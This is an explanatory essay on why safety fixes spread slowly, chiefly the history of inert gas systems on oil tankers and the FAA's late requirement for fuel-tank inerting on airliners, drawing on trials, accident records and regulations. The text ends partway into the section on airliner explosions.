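# Why known safety fixes are adopted slowly: inerting, foams and low-oxygen air in shipping, aviation and buildings

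## What stands between a known fix and a required one?

Inerting prevents explosions in tanks of flammable liquid by replacing enough of the air with another gas, such as nitrogen or cleaned boiler exhaust, that the vapour cannot burn. Sun Oil, an American company, had inerted its whole tanker fleet by 1933, according to *The Tankship Tromedy* (2006), a history of tanker regulation by Devanney, who spent some thirty years buying and running large tankers. An international requirement followed about half a century later, in the first half of the 1980s.

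Other fire-safety measures have also been adopted slowly, and some are still rare. American regulators did not require inerting or an equivalent in airliner fuel tanks until 2008. Many buildings have no sprinklers, and very few use low-oxygen air, kept at roughly 13 to 17% oxygen so that common materials are hard to ignite. Explosion-suppression foam, an open-celled plastic that sits inside a fuel tank and stops flames from spreading, protects some military aircraft and is available for commercial ones, according to SAE International's *Overview and History of Aircraft Inerting Systems* (2021). People have blamed the delays on cost, thin evidence about rare accidents, owners paying for measures that benefit others, divided authority, professional habit and real faults in the fixes. These explanations are hard to weigh against each other without knowing how vapour catches fire and who writes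 the rules.

### How vapour burns

A fire needs fuel, oxygen and an ignition source, such as a spark, a hot surface or static electricity. In an oil tank, the fuel is the vapour that collects above the liquid, in the space seafarers call the ullage.

Vapour burns only when its concentration in air is between two limits. Below the lower flammable limit there is too little vapour to sustain a flame, and above the upper flammable limit there is too little air. The *Revised Guidelines For Inert Gas System* (1983), from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body for shipping, puts these limits at roughly 1% and 10% vapour by volume for the oils that tankers carry. The vapour concentration is usually above the upper limit in a tank full of crude, and below the lower limit in a well-ventilated empty tank. The danger comes when a ship pumps out its cargo or cleans its tanks, because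 fresh air then dilutes the vapour into the flammable range.

Inert gas narrows the range of vapour concentrations that can burn. As oxygen falls from the 21% in ordinary air, the lower limit of that range rises and the upper limit drops, until they meet at about 11% oxygen, the limiting oxygen concentration. Below that level no mixture burns, however much vapour is present and however strong the spark. IMO's working limit for an inerted tank is 8%, which leaves a margin. Devanney notes that the exhaust of a properly run boiler is 2 to 5% oxygen, so a steam tanker was already making the gas it needed and sending it up the funnel.

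The 11% figure is rounded. The true figure depends on the fuel and on the gas that dilutes it, as engineers at the oil company BP explained in *The Development and Operation of an Inert Gas System for Oil Tankers* (1972). All values below are percentages by volume.

| Vapour | Lower flammable limit in air | Upper flammable limit in air | Limiting oxygen, diluted with nitrogen | Limiting oxygen, diluted with carbon dioxide |
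|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | 5.0 | 15.0 | 12.1 | 14.6 |
| Ethane | 3.2 | 12.5 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Propane | 2.4 | 9.5 | 11.4 | 14.3 |
| Butane | 1.8 | 8.4 | 12.1 | 14.5 |
| Pentane | 1.4 | 7.8 | 12.1 | 14.4 |
| Hexane | 1.2 | 6.9 | 11.9 | 14.5 |

Carbon dioxide works at a higher oxygen level than nitrogen does because each molecule absorbs more of the flame's heat. But boiler exhaust is mostly nitrogen, so it is prudent to design for the oxygen levels in the nitrogen column.

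BP also had measurements from working ships. In May 1961 it sampled the air in a tank on the *British Statesman*, which had no inert gas, while the ship discharged Iraqi crude in Kent. The following February it did the same on the inerted *British Sovereign*. Once pumping had begun, the samples from the *Statesman* contained 2.8 to 6.5% vapour and those from the *Sovereign* 1.6 to 10.2%, so both tanks held plenty of fuel. The oxygen level was about 21% in the *Statesman*'s tank and 4% in the *Sovereign*'s. Every sample taken from the *Statesman* during the discharge was flammable, and none from the *Sovereign* was. BP tested only two tanks, but the results match what the chemistry predicts, and BP got them without waiting for an accident.

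Inerting can fail when air gets back into the tank. *Control of tank atmospheres on oil tankers* (Gning, 1992) gives the example of an inerted tank with 11.5% vapour and 3.7% oxygen. The mixture cannot burn, but if a collision lets in air, the tank still holds more than 6% vapour when its oxygen reaches 11%, and a little more air makes the mixture flammable. A tank that starts with 1.5% vapour and 6% oxygen does not become flammable, because its vapour has fallen to 1% by the time its oxygen reaches 11%, and more air dilutes it further. Crews therefore purge a tank with extra inert gas before they ventilate it, and they keep the pressure inside slightly above the pressure outside so that leaks flow outward.

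All this takes time. If the incoming gas mixes evenly with the contents of the tank, the oxygen share after n tank volumes of gas is

c_in + (c_0 − c_in) × e^(−n)

where c_0 is the oxygen share at the start and c_in is the share in the incoming gas. A tank that starts with air at 21% and receives exhaust at 5% reaches 8% when e^(−n) equals 3/16, which is after about 1.7 volumes. Real mixing is less even, and Gning puts the practical minimum at three. On a large crude carrier BP's system needed about 80 minutes to change the atmosphere of a tank once, which makes at least four hours to inert a tank full of air.

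### Removing the spark or removing the oxygen

Operators have two broad strategies against tank explosions. They can remove every ignition source and tolerate vapour that may be flammable, or make the mixture unable to burn and worry much less about sparks.

Much of ignition control consists of instructions to crews, which makes it look cheaper than inerting, but there are many instructions to follow. For washing a tank with an uncontrolled atmosphere, Gning advises crews to limit each washing machine to 60 cubic metres of water an hour and the whole tank to 180, because a greater flow generates more static. The water must be clean seawater, no hotter than 50°C. The hoses must conduct electricity along their length, and the ropes must be made of natural fibre. Crews must not use steam or chemical additives, or lower unearthed metal equipment into the tank until five hours after washing ends.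 The static precautions are unnecessary if the crew keeps the tank properly inert.

A single mistake during tank cleaning can cause an explosion. In February 1984, the crew of the tanker *American Eagle* were cleaning and ventilating tanks in the Gulf of Mexico when they used steam to power a ventilator designed for compressed air. The steam probably produced a strong static discharge. The ship exploded and sank, and four people died or went missing.

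People also can't guard against sparks they haven't thought of. Three nearly new supertankers exploded within three weeks in December 1969 while their crews were washing the tanks. Shell, which owned two of them, concluded that the jets of washing water had generated static electricity, an effect that had not been obvious in smaller tanks. The Roots of Progress' *No silver bullet*, an essay on the history of fire safety, likens ignition control to lining up dominoes and then trying very hard to keep the first one from falling.

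This is an argument against relying on ignition control alone. The BP engineers strongly favoured inert gas, but they still regarded the exclusion of ignition sources as of prime importance. They wanted inerting as well, to protect the ship when somebody was careless. Inert gas in the tanks does not stop oil spilled on deck from catching fire. People also cannot breathe it, so crews must ventilate a tank back to 21% oxygen before anyone goes in. A ship can use both methods, but a regulator who thinks ignition control is good enough has little reason to make owners pay for inerting.

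### From a working fix to a working rule

A fix reaches general use in stages. Someone shows that it works, a few owners adopt it, an official body recommends it, and a government requires it on new equipment. Owners then retrofit it to ships, aircraft or buildings already in use, and have to keep it working over the long term. The order can vary. BP's first two inert gas systems, in 1961, went into existing ships, one of which had been sailing for ten years and the other for seven and a half.

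Much confusion about dates comes from treating these stages as one. Riviera's *Making inert gas systems cleaner, safer and more efficient*, a trade press article, dates the inert gas rules in SOLAS, the international treaty on safety at sea, to 1980. Those rules covered tankers of 100,000 deadweight tonnes or more (deadweight is the weight a ship can carry), and the threshold fell to 20,000 tonnes in 1981. Devanney gives 1985 as the year IMO required the systems on almost all crude tankers above 20,000 tonnes. Gning mentions that existing tankers below 40,000 tonnes were still exempt if they did not use high-capacity washing machines.

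The threshold fell again in 2016, to 8,000 tonnes, but only for tankers whose construction began on or after 1 January 2016, according to Lloyd's Register. The new rule will never apply to a 10,000-tonne tanker begun in 2015. Inert gas has therefore been required since 1980 on some ships and since 2016 on others.

An inert gas system needs upkeep for as long as the ship is in service. A 1973 notice in the trade press, Maritime Reporter's *Tank SAPP Develops Inert Gas Control And Monitoring System*, warned that a tanker with a broken system was as dangerous as one with no protection at all. The company behind the notice sold monitoring equipment and so had an interest in alarming people, but the warning is sound, because a ship that keeps pumping out cargo after its inert gas plant fails will draw air into the tanks. More recently Crossley, who manages loss prevention for a marine insurer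 and sees the claims, complained in *Why do tankers keep exploding* that oil and chemical tankers were still blowing up despite the 2016 change. The rule does not apply to older small tankers, however, so continued explosions do not show that it fails. Judging that would require knowing how many of the ships had a system and how many of those systems were running.

### Who can recommend and who can compel

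In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of accidents and issues recommendations, but it cannot make rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the regulations. According to the FAA, the recipient of a recommendation does not have to carry it out but must respond formally and give reasons. The U.S. Code's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations* gives the Secretary, whose department includes the FAA, 90 days to reply in writing that the department will adopt the recommendation in full, adopt it in part, or refuse it.

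The arrangement still causes disputes. After an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington in 2025, the NTSB recommended ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them, for all aircraft flying in much of American airspace. The Air Current reported that the FAA's response in 2026 was especially vague. Victims' families joined the NTSB's chair in pressing Congress to pass a law.

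At sea, authority is divided among more bodies. Governments negotiate treaties such as SOLAS at the IMO, which cannot enforce them. Enforcement falls first to the flag state, the country that registers the ship. Many flag states delegate inspections to classification societies, private bodies that set and certify standards for ships and earn their income from fees paid by shipowners and shipyards. The port state, the country whose port the ship visits, can also enforce the rules.

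Devanney criticises this system because an owner who finds one classification society too strict can switch to another. He calls the result an auction. He is an angry writer with reforms to promote, so his judgement of people's motives needs some discounting. But IMO documents support his account of how powers are divided. The inert gas guidelines are advisory, and the treaty requires a system that satisfies "the Administration", meaning the flag state's government. Devanney also argues persuasively that one or two large port states can impose a standard on much of the world's fleet, because a tanker that cannot enter American ports has lost a good part of its value.

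No single authority regulates buildings in the United States the way the FAA regulates aviation. Private bodies set technical standards and test products. Fire insurers, for instance, created Underwriters Laboratories to test and certify electrical goods, and its label became a valued mark of quality, as The Roots of Progress recounts. Other private organisations write model building codes, which cover features such as materials, exits and sprinklers. A model code has no legal force until a state or local government adopts it, often with amendments, so the same fix can be required in one town and optional in the next.

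### What to ask about a delay

In any of these cases, we can ask whether the fix worked at the time, what it cost then, and who had the power to require it.

A fix can look better in hindsight than it did to the people who first had to use it. Before Sun Oil, another American company tried boiler exhaust in its tankers, starting in 1925, and gave it up after several years. The chemistry was sound, but the system offered those ships little protection because it was rarely in use. Their voyages were short, and their tanks needed frequent mopping out, which meant filling them with fresh air. The company came to fear that the system gave crews a false sense of security.

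The cost of a fix includes more than the price of the equipment, and it depends on the alternative. The BP engineers conceded in 1972 that fixed foam, carbon dioxide and steam systems for smothering fires were cheaper to supply and maintain than inert gas, and did not interfere with running the ship. BP still preferred inerting, because the other systems act only after a fire has started and the first explosion may wreck them. An owner who had never had an explosion might have decided differently. Inerting also saved money because the low oxygen level slowed the rusting of the tanks, but Sun Oil noticed this only several years after it fitted the system.

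An accident investigator may urge a fix for years without having the power to require it, and a national regulator may be able to impose it only on ships that fly its flag or call at its ports.

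## Why did oil tankers wait half a century for inert gas?

After Sun Oil inerted its fleet, no other owner did the same for nearly thirty years. BP gave away a working design in the 1960s, but few owners adopted it. After the explosions of 1969, governments took fifteen years to make the system compulsory.

### From the boiler to the tank

A flue gas system takes exhaust from a ship's boilers, cleans it and blows it into the cargo tanks. *The Development and Operation of an Inert Gas System for Oil Tankers* describes each part of the system that BP put aboard the *British Skill* in 1961. Its design is close to the one in IMO's *Inert Gas Systems* (1990).

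A fan draws the hot exhaust out of the funnel and through a scrubber, a tower in which gas rises through falling seawater. The water cools the gas to within about 5°C of the sea's temperature. It also washes out soot and at least 90% of the sulphur dioxide, which would otherwise collect in the pipes as acid. On a 215,000-tonne tanker, the scrubber uses 350 tonnes of seawater an hour. From the fan, a main pipe carries the gas along the deck, with a branch to each tank.

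The fan has to move gas faster than the cargo pumps move oil, because a tank that empties faster than gas arrives will suck in air. BP's biggest ships could pump out 18,800 cubic metres of oil an hour and had fans rated at 23,000, a margin of 22%. The international standard of November 1979, which the U.S. Coast Guard's *Regulations and Guidelines for Inert Gas Systems* reprints, sets the margin at 25%.

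This layout is awkward because it connects tanks full of oil vapour to a lit boiler. BP at first relied on non-return valves, but found that all of them could leak. After vapour got into the machinery spaces of one ship, without serious harm, the company designed a water seal and retrofitted it to all its inerted ships. Gas bubbles through a pool of water on its way to the tanks. If pressure in the tanks pushes back, it forces water up the inlet pipe, blocking the flow. The 1979 standard requires a seal of this kind and a second non-return device.

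The inert gas system is off while the ship loads, and the rising oil pushes the gas out through a tall vent on the mast. On passage, the crew tops up the pressure for about fifteen minutes at a time, anywhere from once a day to once a week. At the discharge port, they shut the mast vent and let fresh inert gas fill the space left by the oil. Before washing a tank, they purge it by feeding in new gas at deck level, which drives the old atmosphere out through a pipe that reaches almost to the tank floor. They keep the gas supply running while they wash, and bring in fresh air only when somebody has to go inside.

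The exhaust is nearly free on a steamship, whose boilers work hardest when the cargo pumps are running. On a diesel ship at sea, the boiler may be almost idle, and the exhaust from a lightly loaded boiler contains too much oxygen. BP's crews kept the boiler under load by running a cargo pump that drew in seawater and pumped it back out. On a diesel ship carrying refined products, this could burn an extra 130 tons of fuel a year.

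### One company gave up and one carried on

The company that tried boiler exhaust in 1925 and later abandoned it was probably Standard Oil of California, now Chevron. According to Devanney, it was experimenting with inerting in the mid-1920s. Besides the short voyages and constant mopping out, the company needed complicated pipework because its ships carried refined products, and the vapour of one cargo could contaminate another. It removed the system in 1948, keeping only the blower and the arrangements for loading with the tanks closed.

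Sun Oil took up inerting after its tanker *Bidwell* exploded during tank cleaning in February 1932, killing 18 people. The company developed a simpler system than the earlier one and installed it across its fleet by 1933. In 1942 a torpedo hit the *Bidwell* while she was loaded. Burning oil on deck killed the second mate, but the fire did not spread to the undamaged tanks, and the crew put it out and reached port under the ship's own power. Sun Oil credited inert gas with saving many lives during the war, though Devanney has no details of how.

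An owner who asked around in the 1930s or 1940s would therefore have found one company that had given up on inert gas and one that was satisfied with it. The owner would also have expected to pay for both the equipment and the replacement of rusted steel. Sun Oil itself had at first thought that the carbon dioxide in the exhaust would make its tanks rust faster. The principle was already known, and the US Navy inerted its aircraft carriers with nitrogen during the Second World War, but most tankers went without.

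Explosions were also rare enough for an owner to ignore. BP's engineers quote loss figures for 1949 to 1966, when fire destroyed 46 tankers in about 70,000 ship-years, or about one ship in 1,500 each year, not counting fires that followed collisions. At that rate, a company with ten tankers could expect to lose one about every 150 years. The figures leave out explosions that killed people without destroying the ship, so they understate the danger to crews, but they fairly reflect the risk to an owner's property.

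Official opinion in America discouraged adoption. In 1963 a Treasury committee on tanker hazards thought inert gas was workable only with the boilers burning at their best. BP's engineers, who by then had two years of experience with inert gas, disagreed. The gas in a tank can contain several per cent more oxygen than the ideal and still be unable to burn.

### BP began with rust

BP's work on inert gas grew out of an enquiry into tanker explosions. Sutton, who led the study, recalled in the discussion printed with the engineers' paper that so many people had opposed the idea that the team presented it as research on corrosion. BP was losing steel quickly in ships that carried sulphurous Middle Eastern crude. The reasoning was that if inert gas cut the rusting by about 25%, it might largely pay for itself, without any need for claims about explosions. The emphasis moved to safety because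 Day, chief engineer on one of the first ships to get the system, was so enthusiastic that BP brought him ashore to join the project.

The team fitted inert gas systems to the *British Skill* and the *British Sovereign* in 1961 and left a sister ship of each unchanged for comparison. Over six years, it measured steel thickness more than 1,600 times a year on each ship, just below the deck, where rusting was worst.

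| Ship | Inert gas | Average oxygen in empty tanks | Steel lost below the deck each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *British Skill* | Yes | 12.4% | 0.25 mm |
| *British Talent* (sister of *Skill*) | No | 21% | 0.36 mm |
| *British Sovereign* | Yes | 8.2% | 0.13 mm |
| *British Victory* (sister of *Sovereign*) | No | 21% | 0.30 mm |

The oxygen figures include time spent in repair yards with the tanks full of air. Excluding that time, the *British Skill* still averaged 9.8% oxygen, above the 8% limit IMO later set. The first ship in the trial had the most breakdowns and would have failed today's rule much of the time.

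Errors in these measurements from the instruments, the operators and the uneven steel added up to about as much as a year's corrosion, so the averages are useful only because there were many readings. The best evidence comes from a third ship, the *British Prestige*, which BP built with inert gas in 1962 but with six tanks cut off from the supply. Those six lost 0.15 mm a year, while comparable inerted tanks lost 0.09 mm. Over five years, the crew also removed 7.5 tons of rust scale from the tanks without gas and 4.5 tons from the others. Both comparisons show a reduction of about 40% within a single ship, more than the 25% BP had hoped for.

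Inert gas did not measurably reduce corrosion on the tank bottoms or prevent the deep pitting that seawater ballast causes. Paint could also protect the steel under the deck, so owners who already painted their tanks had little reason to install inert gas against corrosion. BP thought an inert gas system would save about as much on paint as it cost, but Blake, who worked for another shipping company, replied that coatings would work equally well and might be cheaper.

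Inert gas also saved more unloading time than anyone had expected. The gas above the oil is at slightly more than atmospheric pressure, so it helps push the oil into the pumps. The *British Skill* took about 28 hours to discharge before the conversion and about 20 after it. With one very volatile crude, newer ships without inert gas had to stop after nearly a week of pumping and leave with ten feet of oil still in their tanks.

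BP fitted the system to all its new crude carriers from 1963 and to its new product carriers from 1968. It patented the basic design in 1965 to keep it available, and gave royalty-free licences to firms able to supply the equipment. So by the mid-1960s an owner could buy a system that two companies had proved in service, without paying for the invention. In a short history of tanker explosions published by Riviera, Cogels, who owns a company that makes mobile inert gas generators, found little activity outside Sun Oil and BP until the 1970s.

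In 1971 an inert gas system cost about £50,000 for a small product carrier and £150,000 for a crude carrier of 250,000 tonnes. Blake put the larger sum at 1% of the cost of the ship. Hyde, another contributor to the discussion, expected most shipowners to put off buying one until they had to, even where they would recover the money in the long run. Frisk, who had installed the equipment in tankers since the early 1960s, thought owners were more afraid of its complexity and maintenance than of its price. They had some reason to be, because several early installations failed through poor design or the wrong materials, and repairs to BP's prototypes cost about 6% of the purchase price every year. BP expected repairs to cost 1% a year on its latest ships.

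American rules made inert gas a more expensive choice. Britain required every tanker to carry a fixed fire-smothering system and accepted inert gas as one, so a British owner who installed it didn't have to buy another. The US Coast Guard did not accept it and required firefighting foam on deck, so an American owner who wanted inert gas had to buy both. McDaniel defended the preference for foam with a survey in which collisions involving loaded tankers accounted for 218 of 330 tanker deaths. That is a good argument for carrying foam as well as inert gas, but not instead of it.

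BP could not prove from its record that inert gas prevented explosions. About 30 of its ships had run with inert gas for a total of 150 ship-years without an explosion, but the engineers called this a small sample. At the loss rate of 1949 to 1966, a fleet without inert gas would have averaged 0.1 losses over 150 ship-years, so it would most likely have had a clean record too. The convincing evidence was chemical and came from samples taken inside the tanks, which took an engineer to appreciate.

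### The explosions of 1969 and the first rules

The three supertankers that exploded in December 1969 were the *Marpessa*, the *Mactra* and the *Kong Haakon VII*. The *Marpessa* was on its first voyage in ballast, meaning without cargo, when it blew up off Dakar and sank. Two people died on the *Marpessa* and two more on the *Mactra*, which exploded off Mozambique. The *Kong Haakon VII* lost much of its deck off Liberia, but nobody was killed.

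Earlier explosions had changed little. The *Stanvac Japan* blew up in 1958 with at least 19 casualties, and Esso's fleet alone had three major explosions in the 1960s. The 1969 explosions had more effect because three of the newest and largest ships in the world exploded in the same way almost at once, and two belonged to Shell, which had the money and laboratories to trace the cause to static from the washing jets.

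The size of the new tanks also raised the concern that inert gas might mix poorly and leave pockets of flammable vapour in the corners. In the spring of 1970 BP put sampling points at different depths and positions in the tanks of two ships of about 215,000 tonnes. When the crews followed the normal purging procedure, no such pockets remained.

Governments agreed on the principle fairly quickly. In October 1971 the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO, now IMO) adopted its *Recommendation on Fire Safety Requirements for Construction and Equipment of New Tankers* (1971), which advised that new tankers have both deck foam and inert gas. The technical half of the text already included the scrubber, the pair of fans, the water seal and an automatic shutdown at 8% oxygen. But it was only a recommendation, and any government could waive the inert gas after considering the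 ship's layout and cargo. There was no such general exemption for foam, although a ship with inert gas could carry less of it.

BP's engineers did not want adoption to go much faster. They thought legislation would eventually have to force reluctant owners to install the system, but they opposed requiring it on every tanker at once. They feared that crews who did not understand it would misuse it and discredit it. BP itself had needed training courses, manuals and regular visits from shore staff. These were reasonable grounds for phasing in a rule over several years, but hardly over fifteen.

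The United States acted first. From 1974 its Coast Guard required inert gas, but only on newly built tankers above 100,000 tons. Some owners ordered the system for ships that might never call at American ports, to keep that option open. In December 1976 the *Sansinena*, which had no inert gas, was taking on ballast in Los Angeles when the incoming water pushed oil vapour out over the deck. The vapour ignited, and nine people died. Vapour from an inerted tank contains so little oxygen that by the time it has mixed with enough air to burn, it is nearly always too dilute to ignite. After the accident the United States lowered the threshold to 20,000 tons, with exceptions.

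Money probably mattered more in these years than it had in the 1960s. In the boom of 1973, the *Kong Haakon VII*, with a new deck, earned nine million dollars on one voyage of two and a half months, about half its building cost. A few months later the market collapsed, and new supertankers went straight from the shipyard into storage. A rule requiring owners to retrofit old ships would have been much harder to afford in 1975 than in 1973.

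The French company Total had not fitted inert gas to the *Betelgeuse*, a tanker of 121,000 tonnes that did not fall under the American rule. In January 1979 its badly corroded hull gave way while it was discharging at Bantry Bay in Ireland. It exploded at once, and 50 people died. In July 1980 the *Energy Concentration* also broke in two while discharging, at Rotterdam, with 115,000 tons of oil still on board. It was inerted, and there was no fire. Devanney compares the two accidents, which were strikingly similar. But the comparison covers only two ships, and the *Energy Concentration* may have escaped fire simply because there was no spark where one could have started it.

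The Iran-Iraq war was a larger test. Devanney counts more than 500 attacks on tankers and 62 ships lost. Cogels counts 346 attacks, after which 286 of the vessels returned to service, implying about 60 losses. By either count, most of the ships survived the missiles and bombs. In December 1987 two 500-pound bombs hit the *World Petrobras* while it was transferring oil between two other tankers. It and the ship alongside were both running their inert gas plants. Oil burned on the water, but no tank exploded, and the *World Petrobras* was working again 42 hours later. Tanks full of crude are usually too rich in vapour to explode anyway, so not every survival was due to inert gas. It mattered most for ships that were hit when empty or half empty.

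### Which ships, and from when?

Histories of tankers date the international requirement for inert gas to 1980, 1981, 1982, 1984 or 1985. All five dates are defensible because they refer to different ships.

The rule for the largest new tankers was part of the SOLAS convention of 1974, which did not come into force until 25 May 1980. By then, governments had already decided that the rule was too weak. In February 1978 a conference agreed the protocol that introduced the lower limit of 1981, the first to cover existing tankers as well as new ones. Cogels's date, for ships delivered after May 1982, is best read as the cut-off after which a tanker counted as new even if its owner had ordered it earlier. Devanney's dates of 1984 and 1985 fit the deadlines for ships already in service.

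| Year | Rule | Tankers covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | IMCO recommendation | New tankers, unless a government waived it |
| 1974 | US rule | New tankers above 100,000 tons calling at US ports |
| After 1976 | US rule, extended | Above 20,000 tons, with exceptions |
| 1980 | SOLAS 1974 | New tankers of 100,000 tonnes or more |
| 1981 | 1978 protocol to SOLAS | New tankers of 20,000 tonnes or more |
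| 1985 | Last deadline for existing ships | Nearly all crude tankers above 20,000 tonnes and most product tankers above 40,000 |
| 2016 | SOLAS amendment | Tankers of 8,000 tonnes or more begun from 1 January 2016 |

More than five years of the delay came from waiting for enough countries to ratify a text they had already negotiated. Doubts about the technology are unlikely to explain that wait. Devanney blames competition among classification societies and IMO's reliance on flag states for most of its budget. Insurers also imposed a surcharge on large tankers without inert gas, but only in the early 1980s, when the rules were already on their way.

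### What the delay cost in lives

Devanney writes that a strong argument exists for at least 139 unnecessary deaths on tankers without inert gas in the late 1970s and early 1980s. For support he refers readers to a later section of his book, which gives a different figure, "at least 100". The accidents he discusses there come to 95:

- *Betelgeuse*, 1979: 50 deaths
- *Corinthos*, 1975: 26 deaths
- *Sansinena*, 1976: 9 deaths
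- *American Eagle*, 1984: 7 deaths
- *Chevron Hawaii*, 1979: 3 deaths

His casualty list includes other explosions that could make up the difference. The *Maria Alejandra* caught fire off Mauritania in 1980, killing 36 people, and the *Feoso Sun* exploded in Manila Bay in 1978, killing 30. But he marks both causes as unconfirmed, and he doesn't show how he reached 139.

The smaller total is also questionable. Another ship rammed the *Corinthos* at her berth in Pennsylvania, and Devanney says only that the victims might have lived if she had been inerted. Elsewhere he argues that a second propeller on the other ship would almost certainly have prevented the collision. The *Chevron Hawaii* exploded because of lightning. Devanney gives seven deaths for the *American Eagle* in one place and eight in another, while another account has four dead or missing.

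A count of avoidable deaths also depends on which rule governments might have passed instead. If they had made the 1971 recommendation binding, it would have applied only to new tankers, so the *Betelgeuse*, which dated from 1968, would still have had no inert gas. To save the people on her, governments would have had to order a retrofit of the existing fleet by 1978, a few years after the market crashed. They could have done so, and the evidence available by 1972 would have justified it. I would not rely on the figure of 139, but the deaths on the *Betelgeuse* and the *Sansinena* alone make it likely that several dozen people died because of the delay.

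### Tankers outside the rule

By 1990 almost all ocean-going tankers had inert gas systems, according to Devanney. Explosions continued, but most of those he records after that date happened while a crew was replacing inert gas with air, or in a tank supposedly free of vapour, often with someone welding. An inert gas system gives no protection then unless the crew has first purged enough of the vapour. Devanney says few crews he knew worried about this. They watched the oxygen reading rise to a breathable level and paid little attention to the remaining fuel. In an earlier case, from 1979, the *Atlas Titan* arrived at a Portuguese cleaning station properly inerted. Workers then lowered five pumps driven by compressed air into a tank that would not drain. The pumps' exhaust gradually filled the tank with air, and it exploded.

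Small tankers stayed outside the rule for much longer. The limit of 20,000 tonnes made some sense because Shell's research had found the static problem in very large tanks, but static can build up in small ones too. In 1988 the *Fiona*, which had no inert gas, exploded off Long Island after a steam leak charged the vapour in a tank. Devanney pointed out 75 years after the *Bidwell* explosion, where this history began, that the rules still did not require inert gas on a tanker of her size.

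Chemical tankers posed a different problem because they carry many cargoes at once, in separate tanks, and boiler exhaust would spoil some of them. BP had met a mild version of this on its product carriers, where certain spirits pick up the smell of other cargoes. It solved the problem with two separate gas mains and portable valves, but thought that special chemicals might need much cleaner gas. IMO required inert gas on chemical tankers above a certain size when they carried petroleum products, so Cogels slightly oversimplifies in saying that IMO exempted them. In 1981 IMO adopted an interim regulation that took account of chemical tankers' peculiarities, and in 1985 it adopted a replacement that extended to other liquids. The requirements were least complete for ships whose cargo was not petroleum.

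The results were sometimes deadly. In 1998 the *Lancer* was carrying solvents up the Paraná River in Argentina, without inert gas, when several tanks exploded. Two people died, and one of its deck tanks landed several kilometres downstream. On 28 February 2004 the chemical tanker *Bow Mariner* exploded off Virginia while the crew was cleaning tanks that were not inerted. The ship sank, and 21 people died, more than on the *Bidwell*. That November the *Vicuna* exploded while discharging methanol in Brazil, though Devanney is not certain that it lacked inert gas.

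Cogels wrote that almost all tanker explosions this century had involved chemical tankers or ships below 20,000 tonnes. He gives no count, and he sells generators for such ships. If he is right, the pattern suggests that the rule works where it applies. The evidence would be stronger with the number of ships in each group, since a larger group will have more explosions even if each ship is equally safe.

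The lower limit of 2016 closed part of the gap. It also covers new chemical tankers of 8,000 tonnes or more, whose crews may add the gas after loading if they use nitrogen. BP's engineers assumed a working life of about 20 years, so small tankers completed just before the change can trade without inert gas into the mid-2030s. New tankers below 8,000 tonnes are still exempt, whatever they carry.

Larger tankers usually have no inert gas in their ballast tanks. Since the 1990s shipyards have built these ships with double hulls, so that ballast tanks surround the cargo. The cargo tanks are filled with inert gas, but the ballast tanks normally hold water or plain air. If the inner wall cracks, oil leaks into a space with plenty of oxygen. Devanney regards this as the main cause of tank explosions that lead to oil spills. He wants owners to inert the ballast tanks as well, which would also slow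 the rusting that causes the leaks. This has worked on two classes of tanker built in Korea between 2001 and 2003, but SOLAS does not require it.

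## Why was fuel tank inerting not required on airliners until 2008?

The FAA demonstrated a nitrogen inerting system on a DC-9 airliner in 1970, according to Defense Daily's *Hunt for ignition sources does not eliminate dangerous vapors*. It did not order airlines to deal with explosive vapour in their existing aircraft until July 2008. In between, fuel tank explosions destroyed at least three Boeing airliners, and two industry-dominated working groups found that inerting cost too much.

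### The tank above the air conditioning

Airliners keep much of their fuel in the wings. Many also have a centre tank, where the wing structure runs through the fuselage. On many Boeing and Airbus models, the air-conditioning units, known as packs, sit directly below the centre tank and heat it.

Jet fuel is a kerosene that gives off too little vapour to burn until it reaches its flash point, which by specification is at least 38°C. A tank can get that hot if the aircraft stands in the sun for several hours (AINonline, 2007), and running the air-conditioning packs makes this more likely. A nearly empty tank is especially dangerous because the little fuel left at the bottom warms quickly and is enough to fill the space above with vapour. As the aircraft climbs, the air in the tank thins while the warm fuel keeps evaporating, so the mixture gets richer.

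A group from industry and government simulated 10,000 flights to find out how often fuel tanks held flammable vapour. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (1998) put the figure at about 30% of operating time for tanks next to a heat source and about 5% for other tanks. Wing tanks hold flammable vapour less often because cold air flowing past their metal skin cools them.

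The accident record fits this. Excluding crashes, the group found 16 fuel tank explosions in forty years. Eight were in wing tanks and eight in centre or fuselage tanks, although a typical twin-engined airliner has two wing tanks and only one centre tank. All eight wing tank explosions had an outside cause, such as lightning or an engine fire. Five involved an older, more volatile fuel that airlines no longer use.

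Lightning strikes the average airliner about once a year, yet it had caused only two tank explosions, both with the volatile fuel and neither after 1976. Lightning protection must have helped, but the group thought the main reason was that a wing tank of modern fuel seldom holds enough vapour to burn. Civil aviation rules nevertheless dealt only with ignition sources.

### Bombers had it first

Air forces began inerting fuel tanks with engine exhaust during the Second World War, to protect them from gunfire. On the B-47, a Boeing bomber designed in 1947, ground crews loaded chips of dry ice into insulated canisters. Electric coils warmed the ice, and the carbon dioxide it gave off flowed into the tanks. Boeing built about 2,000 B-47s.

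Later aircraft used different systems. The C-5 transport carries liquid nitrogen, and the F-16 fighter injects halon, a fire-suppressing gas, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Safer Fuel Tanks*. The C-17 transport makes its own nitrogen in flight by separating it from bleed air, the compressed air from its engines. In 1983, Boeing patented a way to do this with a membrane.

Johnson, who had taught mechanics to maintain the B-47, told Defense Daily it was inexcusable that an airliner had blown up half a century later. He was right that the principle was old, but a ground crew had to load the dry ice within three hours of take-off, which is easier at a bomber base than at every airport an airline uses. The military nitrogen systems typically weighed about 2,000 pounds, as much as ten or so passengers with their bags. They also needed a lot of support on the ground and broke down too often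 for aircraft that fly all day.

Airlines also had less reason to inert their tanks. Their aircraft did not face gunfire, tank explosions were rare, and no rule required them to reduce the vapour. The FAA held that keeping sparks out of the tanks was enough. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reported that the NTSB had been asking for inerting for more than a decade before Boeing began testing a system for airliners, and that the FAA had resisted.

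### Manila, New York and Bangkok

In 1990 the centre fuel tank of a Philippine Airlines Boeing 737 exploded as the aircraft was pushing back from the gate in Manila, killing eight people.

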